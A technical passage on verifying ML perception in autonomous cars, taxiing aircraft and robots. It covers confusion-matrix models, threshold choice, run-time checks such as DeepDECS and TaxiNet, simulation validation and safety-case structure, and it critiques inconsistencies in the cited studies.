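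The contract for other objects shows why this matters. The car must avoid stopping for an object with probability at least 0.8(1 − 0.1d), which is never more than 72%. The sampled line guarantees 0.068 TP + 0.93, where TP is now the share of objects that the classifier reports correctly. Even at the sampled minimum TP of 30%, the guaranteed probability is 95%, so the contract allows the classifier to misreport 70% of objects. If it reported all of those as pedestrians, a car with a top speed of 1 in the 2021 model would stop needlessly 70% of the time, although the line allows at most 5%. The guarantee must therefore depend either on samples in which few objects were reported as pedestrians or on a car moving too fast to stop, and whoever receives the contract needs to know which.

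Incer and colleagues say that the true positive rate influences the probability of success most, and that the lines hold only for the range they sampled. A proof would have to cover every way of dividing the errors among the wrong reports. For a model of this size, the analyst could fix the true positive rate, let the other entries in the row vary, and use a model checker to find the worst case, as is done with interval Markov chains.

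A straight line also limits how strict the target can be. For a perfect classifier, with TP = 1, the pedestrian line gives a guaranteed probability of only 1.58 − 0.622 = 95.8%, but the true probability is 100% because this controller never fails when every report is correct. The line therefore can't be used to show that the system meets a target above 95.8%. According to the thesis chapter, safety-critical applications often require a failure probability between one in a million and one in a billion. A separate line fitted only to very high true positive rates would allow stricter targets. In the chapter's sensitivity test, which used 20 random matrices for each rate, the probability of a correct stop was close to 1 when the true positive rate exceeded 99%.

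A requirement must also state where the classifier has to achieve its rate. Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) ask in *CODEI* whether a car limited to 30 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian 1 kilometre, 50 metres or only 10 metres away. They run the motion planner in simulation and record which places it checks for obstacles. A combination of sensor and detection software covers an object at a given position if its miss and false-alarm rates there, in the given weather and light, are below a set threshold. An optimiser then picks the sensors that cover everything the planner needs at the lowest cost, weight or power. In their case study, cameras suited cheap and light designs, and lidar suited those that had to save energy and computation. The method does not derive the error-rate threshold, which could come from a backward calculation like the one for the four-look car.

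### Choosing an operating point

Most classifiers output a score, and the engineer sets the threshold above which a score counts as "pedestrian". Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Badithela and colleagues observed in 2021 that engineers often choose the threshold ad hoc, and they knew of no systematic method that took the whole system into account.

The engineer can use the system model to choose a threshold. For each threshold, the engineer measures the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, puts both into the model, and plots the result as a point, with the probability of failing to stop for a pedestrian on one axis and the probability of a needless stop on the other. The system's limits on these two probabilities form a rectangle on the plot, and any threshold whose point falls inside it is acceptable.

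Suppose the four-look car is allowed to fail to stop for at most 0.1% of pedestrians and to stop needlessly on at most 1% of approaches with no pedestrian. The error rates in this table are invented, and the last two rows assume independent errors.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per look | 4% | 1.5% |
| False-alarm rate per look | 1% | 5% |
| Accuracy, half the images with pedestrians | 97.5% | 96.8% |
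| Fails to stop for a pedestrian | 0.47% | 0.07% |
| Stops for nobody | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Only the threshold of 0.3 meets both limits, although accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, are both better at 0.5. Both scores weight misses and false alarms similarly, and neither reflects how the controller responds to them.

If several thresholds are acceptable, the engineer can compare how many failures to stop and needless stops each would produce. If a pedestrian is present at one approach in 50, 100,000 approaches would include about 9 failures to stop at the higher threshold and about 1 at the lower. Needless stops would rise from about 29 at the higher threshold to about 711 at the lower. The lower threshold therefore adds about 85 needless stops for each failure it avoids, and the company has to decide whether that is worthwhile.

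Sometimes no threshold meets every limit. If the limit on needless stops were also 0.1%, both error rates would have to be below 1.84%, and neither setting in the table would qualify. If no other threshold qualified either, the engineers would have to improve the classifier, change the controller or relax a limit. They should also confirm any threshold they choose on images they did not use to choose it.

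### How a correct requirement can still fail

A target for one rate does not determine the rest of the matrix. Badithela and colleagues pointed out that many confusion matrices fit the same precision and recall. Suppose the 2021 car starts at speed 10 and its classifier has 80% recall for pedestrians. If the classifier reports all the missed pedestrians as objects, the car stops correctly 80% of the time, because those reports also slow it down. If it reports them all as "empty", the car stops correctly only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The requirements for this car should therefore set a minimum recall and limit how often the classifier reports pedestrians as "empty".

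A requirement also depends on the controller. Suppose a software update makes the car classify images half as often, so that it classifies a pedestrian twice during an approach instead of four times. Starting at speed 2, it must now detect the pedestrian both times. A classifier that exactly meets the old limit of 1.84% on misses would cause a failure in 3.6% of approaches, 36 times the permitted rate. The new limit would be 0.05%. The unchanged classifier would still pass its old test, so its developers would have no reason to notice the problem.

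Someone has to pass such changes on, and *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) proposes a dedicated coordinator to do this for automated vehicles. Safety engineers choose the scenarios and set the safety requirements, experts build the individual functions, and the coordinator keeps the requirements between them consistent.

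Finally, a supplier can meet the required rate on easy data. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 12% in fog. On a test set with 5% fog, its miss rate is 1.55%, below the required 1.84%. But if 20% of the car's approaches are in fog, the car fails to stop for 0.8% of pedestrians, eight times the limit. Nearly all the failures occur in fog, where the car fails to stop 4% of the time.

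To prevent this, the contract's assumptions should list the conditions under which the classifier must achieve its rate, and the guarantee should apply to each condition separately. *Coordinating Stakeholders* names time of day, weather and vehicle speed as factors that affect the quality of perception. The buyer can also keep the test images secret and run the acceptance test itself.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* gives a bound for scenarios in any order, which can help set the classifier's error limit for each condition. To keep the failure probability of a five-scenario journey within 1%, each scenario may fail at most 0.2% of the time. The analyst then works back from 0.2% to a separate maximum error rate for each condition, so the supplier can't offset poor results in the dark with good ones in daylight.

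## Adding run-time checks and designing the controller around known errors

An engineer who cannot get a better classifier can still change how the machine responds to doubtful reports. This requires a run-time check, a test the software applies to each input or output during operation to decide whether to trust the classifier's report. Because the correct answer isn't available during operation, the check might measure the classifier's confidence, or whether a slightly altered image would get the same report. If the classifier errs less often on inputs that pass, the machine can act less cautiously on those reports than on the others.

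Testers apply the check to the labelled test images too, which splits the confusion matrix in two. Suppose the four-look car's classifier still misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrian images, and the check divides them as follows:

| Pedestrian images | Reported pedestrian | Reported clear |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 588 | 12 |
| Failed the check | 312 | 88 |

The miss rate is 2% among images that pass and 22% among those that fail. Suppose also that in 1,000 images without a pedestrian there are 44 false alarms, and that the check rejects 150 of these images, including 34 of the false alarms. If errors and check results are independent from look to look, three ways of handling doubtful reports give these results:

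| Response to a report that fails the check | Fails to stop for a pedestrian | Stops for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it | 2.80% | 0.56% |
| Hold the present speed if the report is "clear" | 0.75% | 0.61% |
| Brake, whatever the report | 0.04% | 6.9% |

Braking on every doubtful report prevents nearly all failures to stop, but the car then stops needlessly twelve times as often. Holding speed instead adds almost no needless stops and still prevents nearly three quarters of the failures, because a doubtful "clear" no longer undoes the braking from an earlier report.

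If the check only measures confidence and there are two classes, braking on every doubtful report is the same as lowering the classifier's threshold. The check is useful here because it gives the controller a third response.

### The DeepDECS method

DeepDECS, a design procedure by Calinescu and colleagues, automates the search for such responses. It needs a trained network, a representative test set, the system's requirements, and a Markov chain that models the system as if its perception were perfect. It works in four steps.

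1. Run n checks on every test image and sort the images by their combination of results. This gives 2ⁿ groups, each with its own confusion matrix.
2. Add the network's report and the check results to each state of the Markov chain. The true class stays in the state, since it determines whether the system is safe.
3. Let the controller's choices depend on the report and the check results instead of the true class. Leave the choices themselves as unknowns.
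4. Search for values of the unknowns that satisfy every constraint and give the best trade-offs between the objectives.

The search returns a set of Pareto-optimal controllers, and the engineer chooses among them. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

Calinescu and colleagues used two checks. The confidence check passes an input if the network gives its chosen class a probability of at least 80%, after calibration brings the network's probabilities closer to how often it is right. The robustness check passes an input if no change smaller than a set distance (0.05 in the network's input units) could alter the reported class. An extra layer in the network establishes this without trying every change, by using a limit on how fast the network's output can vary. Any other check can be used if it is fast enough to run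 during operation.

### Which probability the model needs

The first evaluation concerns a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint a network reports whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to set off or wait. With the confidence check, the journal version gives these counts:

| True situation | Passed, reported "collision" | Passed, reported "clear" | Failed, reported "collision" | Failed, reported "clear" | Total |
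|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 | 43,379 |

Dividing the 2,302 by all 5,621 collision-course items gives 0.41, the joint probability that such an item passes the check and gets the right report. Dividing it by the 2,482 collision-course items that passed gives 0.93, the conditional probability that an item gets the right report given that it passed.

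The formula in the paper defines the joint probability, but the worked example beneath it prints the conditional one. (The example also prints 242 where the matrix has 180. The result it gives, 0.07, matches 180.)

The model needs the joint probability because a single random step produces both the report and the check result. For each true class, the four possible outcomes must therefore add up to one. The joint probabilities do:

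2,302/5,621 + 180/5,621 + 2,786/5,621 + 353/5,621 = 0.410 + 0.032 + 0.496 + 0.063 ≈ 1.

The four conditional probabilities add up to two, since each group's probabilities sum to one. The model in Calinescu and colleagues' preprint shows that they intended the joint values. Its command for observing the other agent has eight outcomes, whose probabilities sum to one with the joint values but to two with the conditional values, which PRISM does not accept. The proof that the extended chain is valid also relies on the joint values.

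The papers describe only the input and output of the software that extends the model. Its input is the raw counts from every matrix, which are enough to compute either probability. The project's web page, *DeepDECS* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues), offers the software, models and data for download, so a user can check in the code how it divides the counts.

An analyst can still use conditional probabilities after multiplying each by the pass rate for its true class. Here 44% of collision-course items and 61% of clear items pass, so the first cell is 0.442 × 0.927 = 0.41, as before. Using the overall pass rate of 59% for both classes would be wrong. For a robot that sets off only on a "clear" report that passed, this mistake would raise the computed collision probability from 1.2% to 1.6%.

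### What the robot gains from the check

In the robot model, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8 and, if so, is on a collision course with probability 0.25. Travelling takes 9.95 time units, a collision adds 2.57, and each wait adds 5. After a wait, the model samples the situation again.

Let W₁ be the chance that the robot waits when it is on a collision course, and W₂ the chance that it waits when another agent is nearby but the way is clear. Each is a sum over the four combinations of report and check result: the joint probability of that combination times the probability with which the controller then waits. The collision probability is

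0.2(1 − W₁) / (1 − 0.2W₁ − 0.6W₂).

The four combinations call for very different amounts of caution. With the model's 25% prevalence, the chance that the robot really is on a collision course is:

| | Reported "collision" | Reported "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 82% | 1.8% |
| Failed the check | 46% | 9.6% |

Without the check, the controller distinguishes only two cases, with chances of 57% and 3.9%. The next table gives the shortest average journey time that meets each safety target, calculated from the counts and the formula above.

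| Required chance of no collision | Perfect perception | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| 97.2% | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 99% | 11.2 | 16.2 | 23.6 |

At 97.2%, the best policy is to wait whenever the network reports "collision", so the check result makes no difference. At 99%, the robot must also wait on some "clear" reports, and the check identifies which ones. The 99% times also depend most on the assumption that each wait leads to a new situation. Without the check, the robot waits 2.7 times per waypoint on average, and a slow agent might still be in the way after each wait.

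These calculations count a collision only when the robot sets off while on a collision course. The printed model, taken literally, also counts at least 20% of harmless journeys as collisions, because its variable for the true situation starts at "collision course" and nothing resets it when no other agent is nearby. No controller could reach the required 90% under that model. The paper reports controllers that do, so its results presumably come from a different model.

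The source of the 49,000 items is also unclear. The paper describes 20,000 simulated data points, half of them collisions, with 20% kept for testing. That would give 4,000 test items, about half of them collisions, but only 11% of the 49,000 items are collisions.

### What the theorems establish

Calinescu and colleagues prove four theorems about the extended model. The first shows that the model is a valid Markov chain in which the controller uses only the classifier's report and the check results, never the true class.

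By the second theorem, every controller that works with the imperfect network has an equivalent under perfect perception. An engineer can therefore start with the simpler model, which assumes perfect perception. If no controller meets the requirements in that model, none will meet them with any network. The equivalent controller is easy to find. In the robot example, it waits with probability W₁ on a collision course and W₂ otherwise.

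The third theorem applies when the network can give the same report, with the same check results, for two different true classes. There are then infinitely many sets of requirements that a controller with perfect perception can meet, but for which no controller using the network can do as well.

According to the fourth theorem, adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong would be useful, since the controller could do the opposite of what it indicates. A random check would neither help nor harm.

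All four theorems treat the measured rates as exact. When data is limited, adding another check can do harm because it splits the same images among more matrices, leaving fewer for each. The search then favours controllers that rely on cells where the measured error rate was low by chance, so the chosen controller tends to look better than it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that DeepDECS does not compute confidence intervals. Engineers can guard against this bias by recalculating the chosen controller's results with matrices from fresh test images.

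### The robot and driver evaluations

For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues varied each waiting probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran PRISM on every combination. With one run-time check, there are four waiting probabilities and 14,641 combinations. Each controller had to have a probability of at least 0.9 (0.75 in the preprint) of completing a journey without collision. Within that limit, the controllers traded safety against time.

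The second evaluation concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller responds with any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration. The data came from a driving-simulator study, with 25% kept for testing.

The model observes the driver every four seconds. Each observation adds 1 point of risk if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if inattentive. Alerts add nuisance points, and they add more when the driver is already attentive. All three alerts together add 20 points if the driver is attentive and 6 otherwise. Over 45 minutes, risk may not exceed 100 points and nuisance may not exceed 6,000. A driver who was inattentive for 100 seconds and attentive the rest of the time would reach the risk limit.

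Every report and check result had eight possible alert combinations, so there were too many controllers to try them all. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, evaluated up to 200,000 controllers for each set of checks.

The preprint by Calinescu and colleagues measures how close each set of controllers came to the best trade-offs possible with perfect perception. Lower distances are better, but the two columns use different scales.

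| Checks used | Distance from perfect perception, robot | Distance from perfect perception, driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The second check added much less benefit than the first. The pattern was the same in the journal version, which used a larger robot dataset. In most cases, well over half of the test inputs passed at least one check, but just under half passed the robustness check on the driver data.

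The journal version also compares DeepDECS with controllers designed as if every report were correct. For the robot, these controllers' expected results differed from their actual ones, and only two of the expected results met the safety constraint. For the driver, none met both constraints. The robot's network reports "collision" for 39% of nearby agents, though only 25% are on a collision course, so a designer who believes every report overestimates the danger.

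To test the predictions, Calinescu and colleagues ran the robot controllers in the simulator for 100 journeys at each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The gap between predicted and observed results shrank quickly as the journeys grew longer, which suggests that the gap was mostly due to chance. But the same simulator had produced the training and test data, so the experiment could not reveal differences between the simulator and a real warehouse.

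The driver controllers had no comparable test, and the independence assumption is doubtful for them. If the network misreads a particular person's heart rate, it may do so throughout the 45 minutes, whereas the model draws a new error every four seconds.

In both evaluations, one of the four combinations of check results never occurred in the test data. The model assigns that combination a probability of zero, so the search cannot rank the possible responses to it. The engineer should set the most cautious available response by hand.

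### TaxiNet's run-time check

The TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues keeps the controller fixed and discards doubtful images. Standard checks were impractical, partly because the researchers had no access to the training data, so they looked for signs of error in the network's internal activity. A program called Prophecy recorded the activity of 160 neurons in the network's last three hidden layers for 5,554 images. It then learned rules to recognise images on which the network's position estimate was off by more than 1 metre or its heading estimate by more than 5 degrees.

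One such rule, which sets limits on the activity of seven neurons, matched 755 of the 5,554 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The researchers kept the rules that matched the most images and applied them to the 11,108 test images. The rules rejected 1,983 and passed 9,125, or 82.1%. The study describes the 5,554 images as a separate set, but 5,554 is exactly half of 11,108, so it would be worth confirming that the two sets share no images. Any overlap would make the check look better than it is.

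The check helped moderately. Heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the average heading error fell from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. The share of right headings reported as left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. This error leads directly to failure when the aircraft is on the centre line.

If an image fails, the modelled system takes another photograph, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Calculating from the study's printed code gives these failure probabilities, next to those for the model without the check:

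| Control steps | Leaves the taxiway, no check | Leaves the taxiway, with check | Exceeds 35 degrees, no check | Exceeds 35 degrees, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | about 21% | about 14% | about 25% | about 13% |

The check prevents between a third and a little over half of the failures, but the aircraft remains far from safe. The system never aborts without the check; with it, the chance of an abort is about 1 in 30 million at each control step, or roughly 1 in a million over the longest run.

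Unlike DeepDECS, this model correctly uses conditional probabilities. The controller never receives a rejected image, so the model needs only the probability of each report among images that pass.

### Does passing depend on the aircraft's state?

The model gives every photograph the same 82.1% chance of passing, wherever the aircraft is. The study's own tables contradict this:

| True heading | Images | Passed | Pass rate |
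|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 5,538 | 78.7% |
| Left | 2,101 | 1,991 | 94.8% |
| Right | 1,972 | 1,596 | 80.9% |

With this many images, chance cannot explain a gap of 16 points. Pass rates also vary with position, from about 80% near the centre line to 88% in the band just right of it. (The central figure is approximate because the counts in that row of the table add up to 3,275, while the printed total is 3,185.)

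The error hardly affects the two safety probabilities, because the aircraft in the model stands still while the system takes new photographs, and the pass rate affects only how many it takes. The error does affect the probability of an abort. With the 78.7% pass rate for straight headings, ten failures in a row are nearly six times as likely as with the average rate, though still only about 1 in 5 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that separate pass rates for each state would be more precise, and their tables already contain the counts needed to calculate them.

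### Are repeated photographs independent?

The independence of repeated photographs is a more serious problem, since glare can last from one photograph to the next. Suppose each rejection made another rejection 90% likely. The chance of ten in a row would then be

0.179 × 0.9⁹ = 6.9%

at a single control step, about two million times the model's figure.

Dependence could also make the aircraft less safe than the table indicates. The matrix for passing images comes mostly from clear pictures that would pass at the first attempt. A photograph that passes after six rejections in the same glare may be one that the rules only just failed to reject. The network's error rate on such photographs could be much higher, and the study did not measure it.

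Testers can measure both effects by taking bursts of ten photographs from each position. They would count how often all ten photographs in a burst fail, and build the confusion matrix from the first photograph to pass in each burst, since the controller would use that one.

### Delay, aborts and smaller samples

A real aircraft keeps moving while it takes repeated photographs. At 5 metres per second and ten photographs a second, it covers 4.5 metres during nine rejections without a new steering command. The model should therefore include the aircraft's movement between photographs.

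A lower limit on rejections shortens the wait but causes more aborts. With a limit of three instead of ten, the independent model aborts in about 15% of runs of 29 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an abort. An aircraft that stops on a taxiway blocks traffic, while a car that stops on a motorway may be hit. If the fallback is dangerous, the analyst has to count the accidents it causes as system failures.

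The checks also take time. In the DeepDECS evaluations, the confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop, while both checks together took up to 110.2 milliseconds. That delay is negligible when a system observes a driver every four seconds, but 110.2 milliseconds is more than the 100 available for each image in a car that classifies ten images a second.

Splitting the matrix also leaves fewer images in each part. For the four-look car that brakes on every doubtful report, the failure probability of 0.04% is estimated from only 12 test images, the misses that passed the check. The 95% interval for the rate of such misses runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, so the car's failure probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.13%. A second check might leave only three or four images in the cell that matters most.

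*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses sets of possible states instead of separate matrices for trusted and doubtful inputs. The perception system reports a set large enough to include the true state with a chosen probability. A program called a shield then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. For example, if the set for an aircraft is "straight or right", the shield would block a right turn because the aircraft might already point right. Doubtful images produce larger sets, which leave fewer permitted actions and sometimes perhaps none. If none are left, the system needs a fallback, as TaxiNet does.

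## Testing the estimate against the whole system and using it in a safety case

Every failure probability computed so far is for a model of the system. To check one, engineers have to run the real classifier and controller together and count the failures. They can do this in a driving simulator, which renders each image from the car's position after its last action, or on a test track with a real camera and a dummy pedestrian.

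Some simulations save time by replacing the classifier with random errors drawn from the confusion matrix. They can't be used to check the estimate, because they rely on the same assumptions as the model. If real misses cluster, such a simulation will still match the model checker's result.

Before the first run, the engineers should write down the prediction, the number of runs, the starting speed and distance, and what counts as a failure. In the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues, coming within 5 metres of the obstacle counts as a collision, but they describe the failures in their simulator runs as crashes. Anyone repeating the comparison should first confirm that the model and the simulator runs use the same limit.

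### A prediction of 2.8% and 58 failures

The model predicts that the four-look car fails to stop for 2.8% of pedestrians, or 28 in 1,000 runs. Suppose it fails in 58 of 1,000 runs. If the true rate were 2.8%, the chance of 58 or more failures would be about 3 in 10 million.

The prediction is also uncertain because it comes from 100 misses in 1,000 images, which are compatible with a failure probability from 1.9% to 4.0%. But the 58 failures give a 95% interval of 4.4% to 7.4%, entirely above that range, so limited test data is unlikely to explain the difference.

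A smaller test would have been inconclusive. Six failures in 100 runs is about the same rate, but a car with a true failure rate of 2.8% would fail six or more times in 6% of such tests.

### Finding the cause

To find the cause, the engineers need a log of every report and the car's speed after it. They apply the model's braking rule to the logged reports and count how many runs would have failed. If the count is about 28, the reports were as good as predicted and the car didn't respond as modelled, perhaps because the brakes sometimes took longer than one step. If the count is about 58, the car behaved as modelled and the model of the reports is wrong.

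In the second case, several causes could produce roughly the same total. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs, 200 of them in fog.

| Cause | Miss rate per look | Stopped after two looks | Failures | Failures in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prediction) | 10% | 810 | 28 | 6 |
| More misses everywhere | 14.6% | 729 | 58 | 12 |
| 5% of pedestrians always missed | 10% | 853 | 58 | 12 |
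| Misses more common in fog (30%, against 5%) | 10% | 820 | 49 | 43 |
| Pedestrian hidden for the first two looks in 185 runs | 10% when visible | 660 | 58 | 12 |

The fog explanation predicts 49 failures, but chance could easily raise that to 58. Grouping the failures by weather would distinguish the fog explanation from the others. If the classifier always misses certain pedestrians, about 50 runs should contain four misses out of four, compared with almost none if misses are independent.

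If the miss rate is higher everywhere, the simulator's images may be harder than the test images, or the original labels may have hidden some misses. Relabelling a sample of the original images would help to tell which.

Checking the speeds is useful even when the number of failures matches the prediction, because two errors in a model can cancel. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of pedestrians per look in the runs, but 2.6% of pedestrians are undetectable. The car then fails 28 times, as predicted, although the model has both the miss rate and the pattern of misses wrong. A designer who trusted the model might add looks, which would not prevent the failures caused by undetectable pedestrians.

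After the engineers adjust the model to fit the 58 failures, they can no longer use the same runs to confirm it. They need to make a new prediction and test it with new runs.

### Published comparisons

Published comparisons are scarce, and those described here all come from simulation. In motion planning, where software chooses a path while limiting the computed risk of collision, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) finds no systematic evaluation of whether computed collision probabilities match the rates observed in closed-loop operation. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the Caltech thesis chapter, describes its results as validated in simulation, but it reports probabilities computed from the Markov chain and gives no count of observed failures. It leaves experimental demonstrations to future work.

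The braking experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues is the most direct test of a confusion-matrix model. With plain error rates, the model never reproduced the safety probability observed in 500 simulated runs. One possible contributor is that the images used to measure the error rates came from slow, steady drives, while the test cars started more than three times as fast and braked. On a real car, hard braking also tips the camera forward, so error rates measured from steady drives could leave out errors that occur during braking.

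*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* provides figures for another comparison but does not make it. It assumes the same surroundings as the DeepDECS robot study, so the robot faces a collision course 20% of the time. The network initially missed 10 of 210 collision courses and raised 290 false alarms in 2,290 harmless situations. The study computes from these counts that 93.5% of moves avoid a collision. In an example of changed conditions, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300 collision courses, and the computed figure fell to 78.8%.

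The study also simulated about 150,000 moves. In the first experiment, the other robot's position and motion varied over their whole range from the start. In the second, they drifted away from the training data. The table gives the averages for both experiments, in that order.

| Perception | Accuracy | Moves without collision | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 68.6%, 70.6% | 78.6%, 82.5% | 11.8, 11.8 |
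| Random guesses | 50.1%, 50.0% | 81.2%, 84.1% | 14.3, 14.4 |
| Network and controller updated during operation | 85.9%, 80.2% | 90.5%, 91.3% | 11.9, 12.0 |

The close match between the computed 78.8% and the observed 78.6% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two figures describe different conditions. The network classified 44% of items correctly in the data behind the computed figure and 69% in the simulation. Also, under the model's assumptions, a robot that ignored its classifier and always drove on would avoid a collision in 80% of moves, so many poor classifiers would give a result close to 80%.

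The random guesses allow a cleaner test because their error rates are known. If the robot waits whenever the guess is "collision" and each guess is equally likely, the formula for the DeepDECS robot predicts 83.3%. The simulation gave 81.2% and 84.1%. With so many moves, chance should account for only a few tenths of a percentage point, so most of the difference probably comes from the model of the robot's surroundings. For example, collision courses may not have made up exactly 25% of encounters. Engineers can check the rest of the model first by replacing the classifier with random reports at known error rates.

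The study's initial prediction is harder to reproduce. For the printed counts, the same formula gives 98.7% instead of 93.5%. For the later counts, it gives 79.1%, close to the printed 78.8%.

A system's results are more likely to be consistent with a model that predicts a wide range. In the waypoint experiment in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, the model allowed any success probability from 58% to 100%, so even an agent that failed 40% of the time would have been consistent with it.

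The same study also checked the model of motion without waiting for failures, by comparing the moves in recorded runs with those the model allowed. The model covered all the recorded runs, but only about a fifth of the moves it allowed occurred, which helps to explain why the predicted range was so wide.

Motion planners often err in the other direction and overestimate risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* cites several studies in which robots collided much less often than the theoretical limit, so their planners were overly cautious. An inflated risk estimate can make a robot freeze. Too much uncertainty can also make the computed risk misleadingly low. If a pedestrian's position is very uncertain, the planner spreads the probability over a large area, and the share in the car's path may drop below the level at which the car would brake. A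 reviewer can test for this by making the sensor worse in the model and checking that the computed risk does not fall.

### When failures must be extremely rare

The thesis chapter cites failure limits of one in a million to one in a billion for safety-critical applications. The cars it models fail far more often than that, partly because they lack tracking and partly because their detector uses only lidar, while the best systems usually combine several sensors. Badithela expects better tracking and detection to help, but system tests could not easily confirm that an improved car meets such a limit.

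The next table shows how many approaches to a pedestrian a car must complete without a failure to support a limit with 95% confidence.

| Permitted failure rate | Approaches without a failure | Time at 1,000 approaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the number of approaches needed to demonstrate the one-in-a-million limit to about 4.7 million. Any change to the classifier or the brakes may mean restarting the tests.

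Simulation is faster. A thousand copies of a simulator, each taking 10 seconds per approach, could complete three million approaches in about eight hours and three billion in about a year. However, the result applies to the real car only if the simulator produces the rare situations that cause failures as often as they occur on the road. Repeating approaches to the same few hundred simulated pedestrians for a year would not test how the car responds to an unusual coat or a reflection that nobody thought to include.

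Multiplying component failure rates can reduce the testing needed, but only if the backup fails no more often when the primary system has failed. Suppose a camera system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, and so does its radar backup. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each would support those limits. If the condition holds, multiplying them gives a limit of one in a million for both failing on the same approach, using 6,000 trials instead of three million.

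Testing that assumption directly would take about 3,000 approaches in which the camera failed. If the camera fails once in 1,000 approaches, collecting those failures would again take three million approaches. Engineers can speed this up by covering the camera, but that tests the radar only in ordinary conditions, not in the heavy rain that might disable both sensors.

Even slight doubt about an assumption can dominate the result. Suppose a car that gets four looks during an approach just meets a limit of one failure in a million when misses are independent. If every miss instead lasts for the whole approach, the same car fails 577 times in a million. A reviewer who is 99% sure of independence and gives the other case a 1% chance should expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 577, or about 6.8 failures in a million. More test images would not reduce that figure unless they provided evidence about how misses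 cluster.

At these levels, a system test can refute a prediction much more easily than confirm it. A thousand runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Engineers can learn more by testing in conditions where failures are common, such as higher speeds or dense fog, and comparing the results with the model's predictions for those conditions. Agreement supports the model of braking and of errors in difficult conditions, but it does not rule out a rare cause of failure that appears only in normal driving.

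### The structure of the safety argument

A safety case starts from a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "At up to 30 km/h, in daylight and without snow, the car fails to stop for at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk." If the developers support this claim with a confusion matrix, they also have to defend five narrower claims.

| Claim | What a reviewer should ask for | What would defeat the claim |
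|---|---|---|
| The labels match the car's decisions | The action that follows each report in each state, and the rule for counting detections and false alarms | The matrix counts a success when the detector finds someone behind the car but misses the person in front |
| The error rates are bounded | Raw counts, the number of separate recordings, and the system's failure probability at the unfavourable end of the range | The permitted limit lies inside the range, or the model treats an empty cell as proof that an error cannot happen |
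| The analysis covers dependence | Misses counted over whole encounters, and joint misses by the classifier and its backup | The classifier misses some pedestrians at every look much more often than the model predicts |
| The test conditions match operation | Written operating limits, logs of how often each condition occurs, and results for each condition | The car often meets a condition that the test set lacks, or the classifier has changed since the test |
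| The model agrees with system tests | A prediction dated before the runs, every run including discarded ones, and speeds as well as failures | There are clearly more failures than predicted, or the developers adjusted the model to fit the same runs |

The argument needs all five claims, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for missing evidence for another. For example, ten thousand extra images that each show a different pedestrian once would reduce the uncertainty in the error rates, but would provide no evidence about whether errors on repeated images of the same pedestrian are dependent. Only the system tests check the other claims together, but there are too few of them to show on their own that the system meets a very strict limit.

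If the four-look car's limit is 3.5%, the second claim fails before any system test, because the range around the prediction includes the limit. The 58 failures would then refute the fifth claim. If the developers find from the logs that fog is the likely cause, they could exclude it from the car's permitted conditions, which would lower the computed failure probability to 0.7%. They would need new runs in clear weather and a reliable way to detect fog. If the cause is a group of pedestrians the classifier can't detect, restricting the conditions would not help, and they would have to improve the classifier or add another sensor.

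A reviewer should also read the formula that defines the safety property. A model checker can correctly compute the probability of the wrong event, as the mismatched formulas in the crosswalk studies showed. For the four-look car, the reviewer could work through a few runs by hand, including one where the car stops too late, and check that the formula classifies each one correctly.

The safety case also needs conditions for reopening it after approval, such as a new version of the classifier, a change in braking, or a monthly check that finds the miss rate above an agreed limit. Without them, a case that was sound when approved can stay in use after it no longer fits the car.

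### What the standards and guidance ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to cars. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable in both the known hazardous scenarios and those they have not yet discovered.

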